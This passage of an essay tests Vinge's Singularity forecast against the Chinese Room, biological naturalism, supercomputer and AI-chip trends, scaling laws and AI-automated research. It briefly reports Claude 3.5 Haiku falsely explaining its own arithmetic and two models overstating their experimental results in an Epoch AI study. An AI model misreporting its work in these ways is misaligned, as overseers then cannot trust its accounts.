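Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that evidence from language models refutes Searle's argument. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. Words with related meanings are close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". The model builds this map during training and uses it to produce its answers. Many models can also process images, so they can identify an apple in front of a camera and suggest what to cook with it. The article concludes that these models have the semantics that Searle said computers lacked.

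Anthropic's researchers found more direct evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified stand-in for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku out of "features", which people can often match to a concept, and traced how these features affected one another on the way to an answer. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. In the original model, the researchers then replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym for "small" in the right language each time. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

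Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their own internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. Sometimes it reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer.

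An 80% failure rate gives little reason to trust models' reports about themselves. The earlier tracing work also found a false report from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. It had actually estimated the total and computed the last digit separately, then combined the two.

Defenders of Searle can accept all these results. A person with enough paper could do every calculation in Lindsey's experiment, including the injection, without knowing that any of the numbers stood for capital letters. Nonzero counters that the rule books in Searle's room contain no map of meanings. But Searle allowed the rules to be any formal program, so they could include the map, and the man in the room would see only more numbers. Searle also anticipated the camera in his answer to the robot reply.

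Searle wrote that the Chinese part of the system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is a bad description of a model in which the same internal features respond to the idea of smallness in three languages, whatever the words look like. This evidence makes his picture of what programs do look out of date, but it cannot refute step 3 of his argument, because Searle would count anything researchers found in a program as more syntax.

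### The biological case

The best current case on Searle's side is about consciousness and relies more on biology than on the Chinese Room. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Brains have no clean division between what their cells do and what they are, unlike computers, whose programs can be separated from the machines that run them. In Seth's view, brains constantly predict and regulate the state of a living body, and consciousness probably depends on being alive in this way. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

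Seth's view is more informative than Searle's "causal powers", which Searle never specified. It is still a hypothesis, because every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, which makes it hard to tell which features of life matter. Seth's view also concerns consciousness, and it is unclear how far Searle's original argument did. The 1980 paper is about understanding and mentions consciousness only in passing, but in 2010 Searle described the Chinese Room as having shown that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could agree with Seth that language models feel nothing and still hold that they understand Chinese.

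The Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses an objection from evolution. If a creature without conscious understanding could behave exactly like one that has it, natural selection could not have favoured the one that has it. Searle's defenders can reply that animals came to behave intelligently through understanding, and that engineers have found another way. If so, they have even more reason to expect that machines can match human performance without understanding.

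### Where understanding would still matter

If Searle or Seth is right, a Singularity might still happen but be much less desirable than Vinge hoped. The best outcome he could imagine in 1993 was that humans would become their own successors, with minds that could grow and perhaps live as long as the universe. On Searle's view, people who tried to do this by copying themselves into software would leave behind something that talked like them but understood nothing, and if the copy was not conscious either, they would have died.

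The opposite mistake would also be serious. Vinge imagined a superhuman machine as a "willing slave", and mentioned Good's proposed rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Whether this rule covers machines depends largely on whether anything can go well or badly for them. Performance tests cannot settle that, and models' reports about themselves are not yet reliable enough to help much.

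A lack of understanding would matter to the forecast if it caused machines to fail. People often explain a model's mistakes this way. Nonzero mentions a well-known case in which a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not say who her son was. Searle's argument does not cover such mistakes, because he imagines a room whose answers would convince a Chinese speaker. The explanation is closer to Penrose's view, and experiments can count against it but not against Searle's. Anyone who takes such failures as evidence that models do not understand should be prepared to change their mind when the failures go away.

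## Have the signs Vinge told readers to watch for appeared?

By December 2026, most of the signs of failure that Vinge had listed since 1993 had not appeared. People were also building their most powerful systems by training them instead of writing out what they should do, which was the sign he most associated with an approaching Singularity. This is strong evidence about Vinge's own worry, which was software, but much weaker evidence about Penrose's or Searle's objections.

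### The levelling-off prediction

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the critics were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers.

One kind of levelling off, in the clock speeds of top supercomputers, did happen at roughly the right time. In June 1993, when the first TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers came out, the processors in the top machine ran at 32 million cycles a second (32 MHz), according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*. The second-placed machine in November 2002 ran at 1,250 MHz (TOP500, 2002). The processors in LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that led the list in 2026, run at 1,550 MHz, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Clock speeds on these machines rose 39-fold in the first nine years and then by only a quarter in nearly twenty-four.

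The cause was heat. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors, so a faster chip gave off no more heat for its size. Eventually the voltage was so low that current leaked through transistors that should have been off. Lowering it further would have worsened the leak, and a faster clock at the same voltage would have overheated the chip, so manufacturers instead put more processors, or cores, on each chip.

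Total performance kept growing as machines gained cores. The top-ranked machine in 1993 had 1,024 cores and managed 59.7 billion calculations a second. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine has 13,789,440 cores and manages 2.198 quintillion calculations a second. That is about 37 million times the 1993 speed. Growth has slowed, however. The top speed nearly doubled every year until 2008, when a machine called Roadrunner reached 1.026 quadrillion calculations a second, according to R&D World. Since then, the top speed has risen by about half each year.

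The list for November 2026 also had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026) explains in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centers were taking up the hardware. The low number is therefore not good evidence of levelling off. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

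A sceptic could find better support in what Vinge expected to *keep* improving. In a talk to the USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) guessed that if progress stalled, simple, repetitive structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits would keep improving for a while. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) added that people would end up with very good audio-visual entertainment and very large databases, but without the software to exploit the databases properly. This was fairly accurate for a few years. After clock speeds stalled, some of the fastest progress came in graphics chips, which repeat a simple unit many times and which most customers bought to play video games. Researchers then found that these chips were ideal for training neural networks and that the internet's huge stock of text and pictures supplied the data the networks needed, so the improvements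 Vinge had expected even in a stall became the main route to AI.

The cause he gave for the levelling off did not appear either. Chip designers were already using programs to lay out circuits in 1993, and those programs got better. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, though other researchers disputed how much it improved on existing tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, the system Gómez-Serrano had tried on mathematics, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's forthcoming AI chips.

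None of this is much of a test of Penrose's argument. He denied that programs can understand mathematics, but a layout program doesn't need to understand anything, because the engineers using it can supply the understanding. A levelling off would not have supported his argument much either, because heat alone could have caused it. The signs don't test Searle's argument at all, because his Chinese Room, which understands nothing, could also design chips.

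### How powerful is a brain?

Numbers are more useful against the third doubt in Vinge's paragraph, that brains might be far more powerful than most people believed. Participants in the 1992 workshop compared brains with the largest computers of the day. Their host, Thinking Machines Corporation, built the CM-5, which topped the first TOP500 list, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Its theoretical peak was 131 billion operations a second, about twice its measured speed, so 10¹¹ (100 billion) is a fair round figure for its speed.

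A minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, which puts the brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second at most. Another minority thought the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion, which puts the brain at up to 10²¹. Most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had estimated the brain at about 10¹³ operations a second.

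*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt since then. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating. The method that adds up the work of the brain's known mechanisms gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). In his summary for Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he writes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

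| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | First machine past it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| Workshop minority, three orders of magnitude | up to 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Workshop minority, ten orders of magnitude | up to 10²¹ | New Carlisle data center, March 2026 |

The AI data center figures in the last row are theoretical peaks for 8-bit numbers, while supercomputer rankings use measured speed on 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about sixteen digits. The 8-bit numbers are much less precise and quicker to process. Epoch AI's *Methodology* expresses the data center figures as multiples of Nvidia's H100 chip, which it rates at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle reached 690,000 H100s in March 2026,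 or about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The largest site in late 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000 H100s, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations a second.

An H100 does roughly thirty times fewer operations a second on 64-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones, so on the older 64-bit measure Colossus 2 would manage only about 10²⁰ operations a second. But the 8-bit figure is probably fairer for comparisons with brains, because neurons are noisy and seem unlikely to be precise to sixteen digits.

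Colossus 2 has the raw power of about three million brains by Carlsmith's central figure, and about three by the most pessimistic figure from the workshop. Hardware parity arrived at some point between 2002 and 2026, and anyone who still thinks a shortage of hardware rules out a Singularity needs a higher estimate of the brain's computing power than any in the table. No thinking machine appeared in 2002 when the Earth Simulator passed Moravec's figure, as Vinge had half expected. He thought the software would take many false starts, so thinking machines would come only after hardware "substantially more powerful" than a brain.

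One of the two papers Vinge cites for the highest estimate, on computation inside single neurons, has as its last co-author Stuart Hameroff, who later collaborated with Penrose. Vinge's bibliography lists it under "Rasmussen, S. *et al.*", so the entry omits Hameroff's name. The paper treats the protein skeleton of a neuron as a set of automata, simple units that change state according to fixed rules. This is ordinary computation, so it would raise the computing power needed to match a brain but would not make matching one impossible. Under the quantum theory Hameroff developed with Penrose, no number of operations a second would be enough, so Colossus 2 is not evidence against that theory.

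### From software engineering to training

By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. The philosopher Max More had written that human-level AI was fairly plausible but superintelligence much less so. Vinge replied by imagining an analyst in 2050 explaining why neither ever arrived. He thought the most likely explanation was that every attempt at a really large and complex system had gone "down in flames".

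Vinge suggested a way to tell in advance whether a Singularity would happen. If people kept treating the creation of systems as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on failure. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal or at least biological terms.

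This prediction was good, and so was its date. In 2012, fourteen years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics chips. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The programmers chose the network's structure and a training procedure, which then adjusted some 60 million numbers until the network got most of its training pictures right. Nobody wrote rules for telling a leopard from a jaguar. Engineers build large language models in the same general way. Anthropic's researchers titled their 2025 paper on what they found inside one *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

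In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed "training/teaching" among the forms that programming might take near a Singularity, along with evolution and embryology. He also described "Mongo Projects", very large systems that people badly want but cannot specify, though they are sure they will recognise success when they see it. This resembles how companies turn a language model into a useful assistant. People compare its answers and pick the better one, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. Vinge also expected the new software to use computing power far more wastefully than programmers did in 2005.

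The match isn't perfect, because evolution and embryology have contributed little so far, and brains probably don't learn by the usual training method. "Non-deterministic" is also slightly inaccurate, since a trained network is a fixed calculation and engineers deliberately add any randomness in its answers. Vinge seems to have meant that nobody would plan the system's behaviour step by step, and he was right about that.

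The sign matters more because in 2003 Vinge called the failure to organise software the strongest argument against a Singularity. In the world he feared, people "would never master the biological models" that might let them teach machines. He told readers to watch progress in large software projects and in applying biological paradigms to massively parallel systems. Training a neural network on hundreds of thousands of chips is a very clear example of the second.

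Progress on the first trend is harder to judge. The 2007 talk lists the symptoms of failure: increasingly spectacular collapses of software projects, disasters in fully automated systems, and then falling demand for better hardware, since nobody could make proper use of it. Vinge could already point to failed projects at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control. Failures have continued since then, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. But Vinge had said in 1998 that some such disasters would happen even on the way to a Singularity, so they are a poor sign on their own. Demand for hardware, which has risen, is a better sign because in his account it falls only after the projects that need the most computing power have failed.

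### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge also proposed a half-serious law to explain the failures, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this law, software's maximum effectiveness grows only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. Going from one computer to ten would improve the software by some fixed amount, a second equal improvement would take a hundred computers, and a third would take a thousand.

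A relation measured in deep learning looks rather like this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, as long as the researchers divided the computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more training. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power.

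These very poor returns seem to support Murphy's Counterpoint, but software could still improve steadily for decades even if the Counterpoint is true. Hardware power has been growing exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. If the computing power behind the best models grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson gives for the world's AI chips, it rises tenfold in a little under two years, and the error falls by about 6% a year for as long as the growth lasts. The Counterpoint would rule out a Singularity only if hardware stopped growing or if a Singularity needs improvement that speeds up.

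Whether the Counterpoint is true depends on what "effectiveness" means. Vinge admitted in 1998 that his law was "a bungle" as stated, because he had given the word no quantitative meaning. If effectiveness is the logarithm of one over the error, the 2020 scaling law is exactly Murphy's Counterpoint. The result is very different if effectiveness is the length of the jobs a model can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed people on a range of mostly software tasks. They found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By this measure effectiveness has grown 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the hardware itself, although better training methods account for part of the growth.

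Task length seems the more relevant measure, since a Singularity depends on what machines can do, and a small drop in prediction error can allow a model to finish a job it would otherwise fail. The scaling law also describes only one family of methods, so it cannot establish a maximum for all possible software, which is what Vinge's law is meant to describe.

### Has the runaway begun?

By late 2026 AI was doing a real share of AI research, mostly in small pieces. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff had given to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

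Doubling in seven months is fast, but researchers presumably delegate the tasks they think an agent can manage, and a project involves more than a series of afternoon-long tasks. Even if agents did 46% of *all* the work instantly, research would go less than twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other 54%. That would be very useful to OpenAI, but it would be a single speedup, and a runaway requires each speedup to bring about the next one sooner.

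Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) came closer to testing what I. J. Good had in mind, because it required a new idea. The researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results show little about their ability to invent one.

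Hardware shows no runaway growth either. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. That is extremely fast, but in a runaway the doubling time would be getting shorter.

This would not have reassured Vinge much. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the people who caused it, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". His forecast also has four years left. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, there would still be nearly three years for a runaway to start within Vinge's forecast period.
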